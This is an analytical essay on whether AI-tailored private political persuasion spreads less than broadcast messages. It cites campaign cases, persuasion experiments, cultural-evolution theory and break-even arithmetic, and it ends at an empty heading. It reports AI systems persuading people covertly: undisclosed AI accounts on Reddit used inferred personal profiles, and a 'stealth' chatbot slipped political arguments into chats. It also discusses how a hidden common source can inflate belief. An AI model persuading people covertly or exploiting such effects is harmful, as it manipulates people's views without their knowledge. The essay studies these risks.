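# Does individually tailored AI persuasion spread less than broadcast messages?

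## What tailored and broadcast persuasion are

A political campaign that wants to reach a million voters can show them all the same advertisement, or it can have an AI system write to each voter separately and talk with those who answer. The advertisement is a broadcast message, meaning that many people see it in the same form and each can know that others have seen it. The AI system usually tailors (or personalises) its messages, changing what each one says to suit facts about its recipient. Which approach changes more minds depends on how much each persuades its recipients and on what they then pass on to others.

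Campaigns already use both broadcast and tailored persuasion. Before Wisconsin's Supreme Court election in April 2026, the group Defend Our Courts sent texts supporting the liberal candidate, Chris Taylor, to more than 1.1 million people it had identified as undecided. The texts invited questions, and a chatbot answered the voters who wrote back. More than 10,000 people, or roughly one recipient in a hundred, did so, according to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026).

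AI produces broadcast messages too. In the Republican primary for a Texas Senate seat, also in 2026, Ken Paxton paid for a 40-second AI-generated clip of the incumbent, John Cornyn, dancing with a Democratic candidate. Cornyn could respond because he had seen the clip. KSL's *Political campaigns are using AI to talk you into voting for candidates* describes the AI-generated video about Paxton that he released in response in March.

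### Four features that can come apart

Public debate about AI persuasion tends to treat four different things as one. Targeting is choosing who receives a message, whether or not its content changes. Tailoring is changing the content to suit the recipient. Private delivery means that only the recipient sees the message, and two-way conversation means that the recipient can reply and get an answer. "Microtargeting" means using personal data to both target and tailor messages for small groups or individuals.

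The opening text in Wisconsin was targeted and private, but nothing in the version that Wisconsin Public Radio printed depended on who was reading it. That seems to be normal. A Republican strategist interviewed for NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* said that a human almost always writes the first text and that the AI steps in when the recipient engages. Most people such a campaign contacts therefore never get a tailored message.

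Tailoring can also happen in public. *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025) describes a field experiment that University of Zurich researchers ran on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change their mind. For one randomly chosen group of posts, a language model inferred each poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation from their last 100 posts and comments. Other models used that profile to draft replies, and the selected draft appeared in the public thread, where anyone could read or dispute it.

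A private conversation need not be tailored. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had British adults discuss political issues with a chatbot. In some conversations the model received the participant's starting attitude and a written explanation of it; in others it received neither. The distinction is a little blurred, since any chatbot that answers an objection is adapting to the person who raised it. "Untailored" here means that the model starts with no facts about the participant, so the comparison measures the effect of the personal data but not the effect of adapting during the conversation.

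These distinctions matter when someone has to explain a result. If a chatbot moves opinion further than a leaflet does, the cause could be the conversation, the amount of information or the tailoring, and only an experiment that varies them separately can settle it. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, designed theirs for the purpose. They assigned Americans at random to one of four AI treatments or to a control group:

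- a single generic message
- a single message written for that participant
- a six-turn conversation in which the model argued its case directly
- a six-turn "motivational interview", in which the model encouraged participants to find their own reasons for changing position.

Comparing the first two groups isolates tailoring. Comparing the first with the third gives an estimate of what conversation adds.

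### How researchers measure persuasion

Most persuasion experiments follow the same steps. In the first study in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), participants rated their agreement with a British policy position on a scale from 0 to 100. A computer then randomly assigned them to a text conversation with a human or AI persuader, or to a control group that chatted with an AI about a neutral, non-political topic. The persuasive conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. Afterwards, everyone rated the same position again.

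The direct effect is the change in the recipients' views compared with the control group:

direct effect = average final agreement in the treated group − average final agreement in the control group

If the treated group ends at 62 and the control group at 57, the direct effect is 5 percentage points. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average before the conversation starts. The control group is needed because people's answers can change just from being asked twice, or from spending 15 minutes with a chatbot.

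A percentage point is one step on that 0 to 100 scale or, for a yes-or-no outcome, one person in a hundred changing an answer. For example, Sweeney and Visnaw report a one-point difference in *Efficacy of Text Messaging in Activating Hard-to-Reach Voters*, where 5% of the inactive Ohio voters they texted updated their registration, against 4% of those they did not text. Smaller effects can still matter. Text messages raised turnout in the 2018 American midterms by 0.25 points, or 2.5 extra voters per 1,000 people, according to Northeastern Global News' *Political texts can boost voter turnout but only slightly, study finds*.

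The two kinds of point are not interchangeable. An average shift of one point in agreement could mean that everybody moved one point, or that two people in a hundred moved fifty points and the rest did not move. Only the second pattern is likely to change many votes. One American experiment provides a rough benchmark for the agreement scale. Participants who chatted with an AI that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump moved "a couple of percentage points" towards the favoured candidate. David Rand, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that this was not huge but substantially more than he would expect from traditional video advertisements.

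The size of the effect also depends on when researchers measure it. When Hackenburg and colleagues retested participants five to ten months later, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. A direct effect measured right after a conversation is closer to a maximum than to a forecast of what people will think on election day.

Comparing tailored messages with broadcasts requires measuring the tailoring bonus, which is the direct effect of a tailored message minus that of the best available untailored one. The untailored message should be the best available because almost any tailored message will look good beside a weak generic one. Small bonuses are hard to detect. Argyle and colleagues had about 1,800 participants in each of two experiments, enough to detect differences of 2 points or more. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) needed nearly 77,000 participants across three experiments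 to measure an average bonus of less than half a point.

Survey experiments have another advantage over campaigns because their participants are paid to read the message. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) tested a chatbot that slipped arguments about universal basic income into people's ordinary conversations. After five weeks, only a third of the treatment group had encountered the subject. The researchers changed the platform to bring it up more often, but 40% still never encountered it.

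Onward spread is the change that recipients of a message cause in people who never received it. Most experiments can't measure this because researchers recruit strangers, put each one alone in front of a screen and survey only that person. To measure onward spread, they would have to randomly assign whole households or groups of friends, send the message to some members and survey the others.

Even the Zurich experiment, which took place in public, did not measure this. The researchers counted "deltas", the marks that users award to a comment that has changed their view. This count missed readers who changed their minds without awarding a delta, even if they then told a colleague about it. Many people evidently read the comments, since the AI accounts collected more than 10,000 points of "karma", Reddit's measure of reputation.

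How much the omission matters depends on the onward rate, which is how much attitude change in other people results from each point of change in a recipient. Suppose that a tailored message moves its recipients by 4 points and goes no further, while a broadcast moves the same number of people by 3 points at an onward rate of 0.5. The broadcast then produces 3 points of direct change and 1.5 points of onward change per recipient, for a total of 4.5. A survey experiment, which measures only direct change, would have found the tailored message more effective. The real onward rate might be far lower than in this invented example, but it would not take much onward spread to cancel a tailoring advantage of a point or less.

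### From voter files to language models

Campaigns were sorting voters long before they had language models. The political scientist Sunshine Hillygus told Marketplace (2018) that microtargeting goes back to the late 1990s, when campaigns kept their "voter files" offline and used postcards and direct mail. After 2004, campaigns rapidly increased their use of predictive scores, which estimate, for example, how likely a person is to support a candidate or to change sides if the campaign contacts them. In *Political Campaigns and Big Data*, Nickerson and Rogers (2014) considered the most valuable data for these scores to be mundane records of what citizens had done and what they had told campaigns directly, although consumer data got the sensational coverage. David Nickerson, who had been "director of experiments" in Barack Obama's 2012 analytics department, told The Intercept (2015) that no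 one could quantify what big data had added.

Cambridge Analytica, a British political consulting firm, made tailored persuasion a public scandal. In *Weapons of Mass Persuasion*, the psychologist Sander van der Linden traces the story back to a 2013 paper by Michal Kosinski and David Stillwell, who used the Facebook "likes" of about 58,000 volunteers to predict their characteristics. The predictions were 93% accurate for gender but much weaker for personality, where the correlation between predicted and actual scores was mostly between 0.3 and 0.4. Aleksandr Kogan, then a researcher at Cambridge, built a similar app and allegedly sold data on 87 million people to Cambridge Analytica, which used them to target political advertisements. Kogan told van der Linden in 2016, well before the story broke, that his models were not very accurate.

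Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, closed its three-year investigation of Cambridge Analytica in October 2020. The firm had bought large amounts of commercially available data to combine with the Facebook material, but it had no significant part in the Brexit referendum, according to Research Live's *Cambridge Analytica ‘not involved’ in EU referendum, finds ICO*. According to International Institute of Communications' *No evidence that Cambridge Analytica misused data* (2020), the commissioner described the firm's methods as "in the main, well recognised processes using commonly available technology". The affair revealed a good deal about how companies handled personal data, but it provides almost no evidence that psychological tailoring swings elections, because nobody compared the voters who saw the advertisements with a control group.

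After the scandal, a person still had to write every version of every message. Language models have largely removed that limit. Jake Teeny, who studies marketing at Northwestern University, speaks of "the industrialization of influence" in Kellogg Insight's *Is AI Mastering the Art of Persuasion?* (2026), although the same article says AI is for now more useful for targeting than for personalising. The literature review in *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes tailored messages as inexpensive and scalable. It cites studies in which they beat generic messages, but also large studies that found little added value.

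### Two rival claims

Many regulators and researchers regard private tailored persuasion as dangerous because nobody else can see or answer it. Elizabeth Denham, then the British information commissioner, wrote in 2018 that the public may never know whether the "invisible, 'behind the scenes' use of personal data" swayed anyone (quoted in Society for Computers and Law, *ICO Report on its Investigation into the Use of Data Analytics*, 2018). Bodó, Helberger and de Vreese warned in *Political micro-targeting* (2017) against hype and moral panic over the technique, but they too thought its opacity made abuses nearly impossible to detect and fully assess. Van der Linden worries that recipients cannot defend themselves against targeting they do not know about.

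Teeny offers an example of what could go wrong. A politician may have made hundreds of statements over a career, and an AI tool could show each voter only the one closest to that voter's values. Every voter would read something genuine, but no journalist or opponent would see the whole pattern. Opponents would also have no single advertisement to rebut, whereas Cornyn could rebut Paxton's.

*Artificial Influence* (Burtell and Woodside, 2023) argues that AI persuasion might shift opinion before political institutions have time to respond. Ideas ordinarily spread when some people persuade others, who persuade others in turn, but a system that talks to millions at once doesn't have to wait for this. On this argument, the lack of onward spread hardly matters, because a sender who can reach everybody directly doesn't need people to pass the message on.

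The rival claim is that tailored persuasion is weak because nobody else repeats it. An online essay, *Information warfare historically revolved around human conduits*, argues that large-scale influence works by creating people who absorb a message and pass it on in conversation with friends. It rejects the view of an audience as a set of separate targets, each won or lost individually. Friends also adjust what they say to the person in front of them, so a message that spreads this way gets tailored without the sender's effort. A million people who have each received a different argument share no slogan and have little sign that anyone agrees with them. A broadcast can provide both a slogan and that sign, and may create common knowledge, in which everyone knows the message and knows that others know it.

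Both claims depend on private messages staying private, and often they do not. *Persuasion Gains and Losses from Peer Communication* (2025), a theoretical paper, instead assumes that peers quickly echo or amplify what one of them has received. Wisconsin Public Radio could quote the chatbot's opening text because someone had shared it with the station. Ad archives, the public databases of political advertising, make some other targeted messages public.

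The claims are also compatible. Private messages could change few minds and still escape correction, which might be enough to swing a close election. Opponents can attack a broadcast, just as supporters can repeat it. If the attacks persuade more bystanders than the supporters do, the onward rate is negative, and the sender would have done better to keep the message private.

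## What theories of cultural transmission predict

Most theory about how messages spread from person to person comes from older research on mass media and from cultural evolution, the study of how ideas, habits and skills pass between people and change along the way. Nearly all of this theory predates language models, so its implications for private messages that an AI tailors to one reader are mostly inferred, though a few writers discuss individual targeting or AI directly.

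### Who learns from whom

In the 1970s the geneticist Luigi Luca Cavalli-Sforza and the biologist Marcus Feldman began to apply the mathematics of population genetics to culture. Feldman describes their three main modes of transmission in Stanford News' *Q&A with Stanford’s Marcus Feldman on the extension of biology through culture*. People learn from their parents, which keeps religious attitudes and political preferences fairly stable. They learn from peers, who influence their tastes in entertainment, food and clothes, and from older people outside the family, such as teachers.

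*Cultural transmission of attitudes and behaviours from parents, peers and grandparents* describes two ways people can learn from older people outside the family. In many-to-one transmission, a like-minded community influences each young person, which often produces uniformity and lasting tradition. In one-to-many transmission, a single teacher or celebrity influences many people and can change a culture quickly. Hewlett, De Silvestri and Guglielmino (2002), in *Semes and Genes in Africa*, also count television and the internet as one-to-many. They compare person-to-person spread to the spread of a disease, because people who often meet someone with an idea are more likely to adopt it.

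A broadcast starts as one-to-many transmission, and its recipients can then pass it from person to person, as can recipients of a tailored message if they talk about it. Many-to-one pressure, in which several people correct one, is a bigger obstacle to the tailored message's spread. Hewlett, Boyette and colleagues (2024), in *Cultural transmission among hunter-gatherers*, describe camps of about 25 to 35 people, where several people nearby may respond with a word, a look or a touch when a child breaches a norm. An adult who voices a new political opinion to family can meet something similar. Some relatives have probably heard a broadcast argument already and may back it up, whereas the recipient of a private message may be the only person in the room who knows its argument.

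In *Rates of cultural change and patterns of cultural accumulation in stochastic models*, Aoki, Lehmann and Feldman (2011) found that, contrary to a common belief, one-to-many transmission doesn't make culture change faster in the long run unless teachers invent more than other people do. They modelled a band of 25 people in which, at each step, one newborn learns a cultural trait from somebody and one person dies. If newborns copy someone at random, a variant that one person invents has a 4% chance of eventually taking over the band. If every newborn copies the same teacher, the chance rises to 52% for the teacher's inventions and falls to 2% for anybody else's, so the average across the band is still 4%. However, when a teacher's invention does take over, it does so in about 4 generations instead of 24.

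Aoki and colleagues warn that such models are extremely simplified and that their numbers are useful only for comparing one mode of transmission with another. A persuader wants one particular idea to win, whatever the overall pace of change, so the relevant comparison is 52% against 4%. Being the source that everyone copies is a great advantage, and in this model the advantage does not depend on the learners talking to one another.

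### Which ideas people copy

Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, whose 1985 book helped to found the field, asked how people choose what to copy. Their answer was that people use rules of thumb, which researchers call transmission biases. People may copy the majority or prestigious individuals. They may also favour an idea for its content, for example because it is useful or easy to remember. Acerbi (2016), in *A Cultural Evolution Approach to Digital Media*, gives the example of a visitor looking for dinner in an unfamiliar town, who does better to pick a restaurant full of customers than to follow the first person in the street.

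Tailoring changes an argument's content to make it more attractive to one person, but onward spread depends on how attractive the next person finds it. An argument that an AI has built around a nurse's night shifts may not appeal to her brother. The loss of spread could be small, because people tend to associate with others like themselves.

A broadcast can also benefit from the popularity bias. Its viewers may see how many people liked it or hear friends mention it, and fake accounts can imitate both signals. A private message has neither signal. A chatbot can tell its user that most people agree, but the message itself gives the user no independent evidence of this.

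Strong conformity makes it very hard for new ideas to spread. In another version of the model by Aoki and colleagues, each newborn looks at four people and nearly always adopts the majority's variant. One person's invention then has about a one in seven million chance of taking over a band of 25. A sender who reaches thousands of people at once does not start from a single convert, so this figure exaggerates the difficulty. But converts count towards a majority only if they show that they have changed. Suppose each person looks at three others and adopts the majority view. If 60% of the population holds the new view and all of them show it, the chance of adopting it is 65%. If half of those converts keep quiet and seem to hold the old view, only 30% of the population visibly supports the new one and the chance drops to 22%.

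Prestige raises the same difficulty, because people recognise it partly by watching whom others defer to, and nobody can watch a private chat. It is unclear how much any of this matters online. Acerbi (2023), in *Digital Culture*, reports that people in experiments consistently underuse social information, even when copying others would help them. Acerbi also discusses a study of how rumours spread on Twitter, in which a model of unbiased copying fitted the data better than models of the biases tested. Broadcasts may therefore gain less from visible popularity than Boyd and Richerson's theory suggests.

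### Ideas that people rebuild

The anthropologist Dan Sperber doubts that people copy ideas in the strict sense. On his account, a listener picks up some cues, fills the gaps from memory and expectation, and produces a new version for the next listener. Versions that suit ordinary human minds keep turning up, no matter which version the chain of retellings began with. Sperber and his followers call these stable forms cultural attractors.

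If this is right, people will often lose a broadcast's wording the first time they retell it, which shrinks the broadcast's advantage over a tailored message. The effect then depends on how the messages change as people retell them. Suppose an AI persuades a baker to support a congestion charge with an argument about early-morning deliveries. She may just tell her husband that the charge will clear the roads, and thousands of people who received quite different arguments could arrive at the same short version.

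When a conclusion is hard to believe without its supporting argument, retellings will tend to drift back towards what people already thought. Tailoring might help most in persuading people of these conclusions, which would then spread poorly. Sperber's theory therefore implies that how much tailoring reduces spread depends on the idea.

### From the media to friends

When Paul Lazarsfeld and his colleagues studied the American presidential election of 1940, they unexpectedly found that other people had influenced voters more than the mass media had. They proposed a "two-step flow", in which ideas pass from radio and print to opinion leaders and from them to less active people. Elihu Katz, who developed the theory with Lazarsfeld, reviewed later studies in *The Two-Step Flow of Communication* (1957) and concluded that they had largely corroborated and refined the theory.

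Bennett and Manheim (2006) are among the few theorists who address individual targeting. *The One-Step Flow of Communication* argues that public communication in the United States has moved from two steps, in which some people pass messages on to others, to one, in which senders aim refined messages directly at individuals. Bennett and Iyengar (2008) point out that the two-step model came from a society where relatively many people belonged to parties, churches, unions and service organisations. If fewer people now belong to such groups, people will pass on broadcasts less too, and the difference in spread between broadcast and tailored messages will be smaller.

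It is also possible that the second step survived but researchers stopped measuring it. *Getting The Message Out* (2008) criticizes early research on internet campaigning for examining the direct flow of information carefully but leaving out the indirect flow.

A sender who accepts the two-step flow theory could tailor messages to individual opinion leaders. The sender would have to find these people and give them something they could use in front of others. Some may identify themselves by replying. The few Wisconsin voters who wrote back to the campaign's chatbot may well talk about politics more than most people do. Nobody has shown this, but if it is true, those conversations could reach many people who never wrote to the chatbot.

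### Ideas that need several sources

A rumour or a job tip can spread through a single contact. The sociologists Damon Centola and Michael Macy argued in 2007 that many beliefs and behaviours can't, because people wait until several of their contacts have adopted them. They called this complex contagion and gave several reasons for it. A surprising claim becomes more credible when more people vouch for it, and an unusual act looks more legitimate when others have already done it. Some things, such as a new messaging service, are of little use until friends have them.

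Silence among persuaded people reduces complex contagion more than simple contagion. Suppose a campaign persuades a random 10% of a population, and someone has ten contacts. If everyone who was persuaded speaks up, this person has a 65% chance of hearing from at least one of them and a 26% chance of hearing from at least two. If only one in five ever mentions the subject, those chances fall to 18% and 1.6%. If adoption requires hearing from two contacts, a fivefold cut in the number of people who speak up therefore cuts adoption about sixteenfold.

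Centola and Macy also showed that complex contagions spread best through clusters of people with many friends in common, so contacting isolated individuals across a whole country is a poor way to start one. This is a problem with targeting rather than tailoring, since a sender can write a different message to every member of the same choir or football club. Whether the members would then notice one another's change of mind is a separate question. Centola and Macy did not discuss AI messages.

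### Knowing that others know

In *Rational Ritual* (2001), the game theorist Michael Chwe argues that when people want to act only if others do too, they need common knowledge, which public ceremonies and advertisements with huge audiences can provide. One of his examples is Apple's commercial for the Macintosh during the 1984 Super Bowl. The Macintosh was incompatible with existing computers, so a buyer had reason to care whether other people would buy it, and every viewer knew that millions were watching.

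A tailored message delivered in private can give every recipient the same belief and still leave them unable to act on it together. For example, a hundred tenants might each be willing to join a rent strike if at least fifty neighbours did. If an AI separately persuades each of them that the strike is justified, but none has reason to think the others are persuaded, nobody strikes. The AI could tell each tenant about the other conversations, but the tenants would have to believe it and also believe that their neighbours had been told and had believed it.

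This disadvantage applies only where people need to coordinate. Somebody who favours lower fuel duty can hold that opinion, and vote on it in a secret ballot, without knowing what anyone else thinks. Under Chwe's theory, broadcasts therefore have a large advantage in building support for protests, boycotts and new parties that need to look viable, but hardly any in changing private opinions on policy, which are what most persuasion experiments measure. Chwe's claim is about public messages and coordination, and applying it to AI persuaders is an inference.

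### How people check what they are told

Hugo Mercier, a cognitive scientist who has worked with Sperber, argues that people are not gullible. In the account that Acerbi (2026) summarises in *The cultural ecology of social media*, people guard against misinformation by checking whether a claim is plausible, adjusting their trust in the speaker and reasoning about the arguments. Acerbi also draws on Mercier to argue that propaganda rarely changes people's minds, and that they are more likely to be persuaded by convincing arguments within relationships they trust.

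A chatbot can argue well because it can respond to a person's particular objection. But it has no long-standing relationship with that person, and it may be working for someone whose interests differ from theirs. On Mercier's theory, tailoring should help most when it supplies better reasons, and little when it merely flatters someone's personality or group.

The strengths are reversed when the recipient passes the claim on. Her friends trust her, but they will ask why she changed her mind. If she understood the argument, she can repeat and defend it. If she was persuaded by a statistic she can no longer source, or a comparison that fitted only her own life, her friends have little to go on except her word. Mercier's theory also limits what broadcasts can gain from repetition, since hearing a claim ten times from one untrusted source should not count as ten reasons to believe it.

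### Why people bother to share

The theories so far are mainly about the person who receives an idea. Acerbi asks what the person sharing it gains. He argues that people on social media post and share mostly to manage their reputation, show which groups they belong to, or join in something others are doing, and that information often spreads as a by-product. For example, academics who post links to new papers do inform their colleagues, but they are generally promoting themselves or showing that they keep up with the field.

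People can therefore be very interested in something privately without passing it on. A contributor to a book club on the website Cognition and Culture gives the example of a popular Facebook page that sometimes posted health misinformation. Its users interacted less with sex-related posts than with any other kind, even though such material attracts attention, because sharing it publicly would have made them look bad.

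Acerbi does not discuss tailored AI messages, but his account suggests two reasons they might spread less than broadcast ones. Content that shows group membership has to be easy to recognise and hard to misread. Unlike a well-known slogan or clip, an argument that only one person has seen cannot meet that condition. Acerbi also argues that meme templates succeed because they give people a familiar structure to which they need to add very little. A tailored message is not part of a shared series, so people cannot join in this way.

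The incentive is different when people share arguments to show competence. Acerbi notes that novel or distinctive contributions can signal creativity, so a person may gain from making a good argument that nobody else in the group has heard. An AI could even tailor a message to make its recipient look clever to a particular audience. The theory would then predict that tailoring increases onward spread, provided that the recipient can present the argument as her own, since she has less to gain from saying that a campaign's chatbot gave it to her.

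Acerbi's account is still new, and in *Digital media and cultural evolution*, Acerbi (2026) says he is now testing it, for example by showing that the features associated with engagement vary between online communities. He also accepts that people will not pick up content unless they understand it and find it appealing, whatever it might do for their reputation.

### The case that tailoring loses amplification

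Together, these theories suggest that a tailored private message misses much of the social amplification available to a broadcast, though none of the theorists makes the whole argument. For example, two colleagues, Ana and Ben, might both come to support a ban on cars in the town centre. If a television advertisement persuaded them, either can mention it at lunch and expect the other to know it. Others at the table may have seen it too, and someone may repeat its slogan as a joke.

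If an AI persuaded Ana and Ben separately, Ana may have read about her son's asthma and Ben about the revenue of his wife's shop. They haven't read the same message, so Ana must explain her view to Ben from the beginning. Neither knows that the other has also changed their mind, so each may expect an argument. Ana also gains little standing from passing on a message that a machine wrote about her own family.

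These losses reinforce one another. People who expect disagreement are less likely to speak, so others don't discover the agreement that would have encouraged them to speak too. Even when Ana and Ben do speak, their reasons differ so much that they may take a while to notice they want the same thing.

Tailoring causes only part of this. Ana and Ben would know just as little about each other's views if the AI had privately sent them both the same text. When a tailored message is posted publicly, as in the Zurich experiment on Reddit, other people can see whether the recipient accepts it, but the message is still written for one person. So private delivery hides acceptance, while tailoring removes the shared text and makes the message less useful for showing group membership.

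### Passing on the conclusion

People may not need a shared text, because they can pass on a conclusion in their own words. Sperber's theory strongly supports this, as does Acerbi's view that exact copying explains little about what succeeds online. For example, Ana can tell her sister that the town centre would be better without cars, even if her sister never sees the message about asthma.

People can reword a short conclusion such as "Vote for Taylor" without changing its meaning, but they might lose parts of a five-part pension reform. Someone who hears only the conclusion, without the arguments for it, also has to rely on trust in the speaker. If Mercier is right, that trust may be enough between sisters but not between acquaintances.

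Whom people tell about an AI's conclusion may depend on how they see the AI. In the *Context congruence* experiments, people tended to pass on to novices what they had learned from experts, and to peers what they had learned from peers. Someone who treats a chatbot as an expert might therefore repeat its conclusions more often to people who seem to know less, such as children or new colleagues, than to friends of equal standing. The experiments did not involve political persuasion by AI, so this is a guess.

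Rewording doesn't reduce the other losses. Ana still has to decide that the subject is worth raising, and she can't see that Ben agrees. She may also have little time to raise it, if her change of mind fades as fast as the AI's effect did in the follow-up by Hackenburg and colleagues.

### A hidden common source

Another reply is that the lack of a shared text is an advantage. When several people repeat the same slogan, a listener can guess that they all saw the same advertisement and count them as one source. When one AI has persuaded several people with different arguments, the listener doesn't have this clue, so they look like independent witnesses who have reached the same conclusion.

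A simple calculation shows how much a hidden common source could mislead a listener. Suppose Carla gives a claim even odds of being true, and thinks one sensible friend's agreement with it should double those odds. If three friends each judged the claim true independently, her odds should rise to 8 to 1, a probability of 89%. If all three accepted one source's word without judging the claim themselves, they should count as only one friend, and her odds should rise to 2 to 1, or 67%. If she doesn't know about the common source, she will end up at 89% when only 67% is justified.

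The effect matters even more under complex contagion, because three apparently separate confirmations may be enough to persuade a hesitant person. Three friends with different reasons also give Carla more arguments than three friends repeating one slogan, and the extra arguments may deserve some weight even after she learns where they came from.

For any of this to happen, the three friends must belong to Carla's circle and raise the subject without mentioning the chatbot. The case for lost amplification gives reasons to expect that they will stay silent. Both arguments can be right, because private tailoring may produce fewer visible supporters while making each of them more convincing. Which effect is larger depends on how often converts speak and how much weight listeners give to independence, and neither can be estimated from theory alone. People tend to underuse social information, which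 suggests that the extra weight could be modest.

The sender also takes a risk. If Carla learns that one campaign was behind all three conversations, she may trust the claim less than if she had seen an open advertisement. This reply combines theories from Mercier and from Centola and Macy, who did not apply them to people persuaded by a single AI.

### One model, many private conversations

The remaining reply builds on Burtell and Woodside's argument that a sender with direct reach doesn't need amplification. A model that talks privately to millions of people is one source with many learners, which seems like one-to-many transmission with varied wording.

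The closest support comes from Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues (2023), who define "machine culture" as culture that machines mediate or generate. *Machine culture* describes chatbots as "cultural models", which people learn from as they would from another person, and compares them with teachers. It also suggests that language models may speed up a shift towards explicit persuasion through interactive argument. Calling a chatbot a "one-to-many" model is an inference from Cavalli-Sforza and Feldman, not a claim in the paper.

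*Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (2026) summarises an argument by Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik and colleagues that large models are more like markets, bureaucracies and the printing press than intelligent agents. On this view, models reorganise what people have already written and return it in a reduced form. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) adds that the biases of AI systems increasingly shape the content people receive through them. A widely used model could then push many people in the same direction without anyone planning a campaign.

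Brinkmann and colleagues see two possible futures. Market forces and regulation might leave a few dominant models, making culture less diverse. Or models might become so personalised that each reinforces its user's view of the world. The researchers liken this second outcome to the Tower of Babel, and fear that people would lose their shared perception of the world and find it harder to talk to each other.

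A persuasion campaign fits neither picture exactly. Its arguments differ from person to person, as in the Babel scenario, but the sender wants everyone to reach the same conclusion. Unlike the models in the Babel scenario, which agree with their users, a persuader's model is meant to change the user's mind. If the campaign succeeds, people's opinions become more alike but their reasons become more varied. People might then agree on a ballot question but still find it difficult to discuss.

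The teacher in the model by Aoki and colleagues has more influence than an AI persuader, because every newborn copies the teacher outright. Campaign chatbots reach only the people who answer them, usually shift opinion by a few points, and compete with other sources that the same people hear. An assistant that people consult daily is closer to the teacher than a campaign's text messages are. But even then, opinions that depend on one source are easy for the next source to change. Cavalli-Sforza and Feldman associated one-to-many transmission with rapid change because each successive figure can change what many people believe, and a later AI model, or a rival's, could do so too.

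Pupils in a classroom also hear the same lesson together, so they know what the others have heard and can see who accepts it. Television viewers have some of that knowledge too. People who talk privately with the same AI share a source but lack this knowledge of one another. That may not matter for a campaign that only needs votes, but it probably would for one that needs a crowd in the street.

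## Mathematical models of private and public messages

Theories of cultural transmission explain why a broadcast might spread further than a private message, but not how much further it would have to spread to make up for a weaker direct effect. Simple arithmetic can give that figure, and more elaborate models can include factors the arithmetic leaves out, such as voters comparing their messages.

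### Adding up direct and onward change

Suppose a campaign approaches N people, a share a of them pay attention, and those who do move by d points on average. The total direct change is then N × a × d points. For example, if the campaign approaches 1,000 people, and half of them pay attention and move by 4 points on average, the direct change is 2,000 points.

These people then influence others. At an onward rate of 0.2, their 2,000 points of change produce 400 points in the people they talk to, who produce 80 points in the people *they* talk to, then 16, and so on. Each round is r times the one before:

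total change = N × a × d × (1 + r + r² + r³ + …)

To add up the series in brackets, call it S. Multiplying S by r gives the same series without the 1 at the start, so rS = S − 1, which means that S = 1 / (1 − r). Therefore:

total change = N × a × d / (1 − r)

In the example, the total is 2,500 points. The formula works only if r is below 1, because otherwise the rounds never shrink. For a broadcast with a direct effect of 3 points and an onward rate of 0.5, later rounds raise the total from 4.5 points per recipient to 6.

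Watts, Peretti and Frumin (2007), in *Viral Marketing for the Real World*, derive the same formula for advertising and calculate the rate at which each participant brings in new ones for several real campaigns. A campaign for a cold-water laundry detergent started with 960,954 people and gained 40,679 more through sharing, a rate of 0.041. The rate was 0.583 for a gun control petition, 0.769 for an appeal for victims of Hurricane Katrina, and between 0.51 and 0.97 for seven advertisements on the Huffington Post website. These are not estimates of r, because people can sign a petition or open an advertisement without changing their minds. But they show that the rate can vary widely between public messages and usually stays below 1 even for messages designed to be shared.

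The formula holds only if r is the same in every round, which it wasn't in the detergent campaign. People on the original mailing lists brought in an average of 0.036 others each, but those newcomers brought in an average of 0.14. The formula also requires that there are always new people to influence, but a broadcast that has reached most of a town leaves few who haven't seen it. Opinions must also last long enough for people to pass them on. The formula gives the same result for ten people who each move 1 point as for one person who moves 10. Under complex contagion this would be wrong, because scattered converts might influence nobody.

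### How much onward spread a broadcast needs

Suppose that a tailored message and a broadcast reach equal numbers of people, who pay them equal attention, and that the tailored message doesn't spread at all. The broadcast catches up when its direct effect divided by (1 − r) equals the direct effect of the tailored message. Rearranged, this gives:

break-even r = 1 − (broadcast effect / tailored effect)

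Hackenburg and colleagues found that tailoring added an average of 0.43 points to the persuasive effect of conversations with AI. If a broadcast moves people by 10 points and a tailored message by 10.43, the break-even rate is about 0.04. To match the tailored message, the broadcast would need to produce only one point of change in other people for every 25 points in its recipients. Other experiments have found that tailoring increases the direct effect by 41% or 70%, which puts the break-even rate at about 0.29 or 0.41.

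These figures are too low if recipients of the tailored message also talk about it. With a 41% advantage and an onward rate of 0.2 for the tailored message, the broadcast would need a rate of 0.43 instead of 0.29.

Differences in attention can matter more than the tailoring bonus. The table shows the onward rate a broadcast needs when either message gets 50% more attention than the other, still assuming that the tailored message does not spread.

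| Direct advantage of tailoring | Equal attention | Tailored message gets 50% more | Broadcast gets 50% more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3% | 0.04 | 0.36 | Already ahead |
| 41% | 0.29 | 0.53 | Already ahead |
| 70% | 0.41 | 0.61 | 0.12 |

People might pay more attention to a message about their own lives, which would favour tailoring, but a long conversation takes much more effort than watching or reading an advertisement. In Wisconsin, about one recipient in a hundred answered the campaign's text. Even if the chatbot had moved everyone who replied by 10 points, the average change among everyone the campaign texted would have been only 0.1 points. A broadcast that half of its audience noticed could match this by moving those people 0.2 points.

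Low attention and a weak message can be hard to tell apart. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, one openly persuasive conversation shifted attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary), while eight weeks of stealth persuasion shifted them by 0.034. If the whole stealth effect came from the 60% who encountered the subject, basic income, it averaged 0.057 standard deviations per exposed person. That is still far below 0.36, so missing the message explains only a small part of the gap. Those who did encounter it mostly got a weaker message, because the chatbot had instructions to mention basic income in passing and at most once per relevant session.

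The number of people approached also depends on cost. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) estimates that chatbots cost $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, including the cost of getting people to talk to them, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. If only the traditional methods produced onward spread, a spread rate between 0.26 and 0.52 would cancel the chatbots' cost advantage. But these estimates compare AI with traditional methods in general, not tailored messages with broadcasts.

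### Private messages to voters who do not talk

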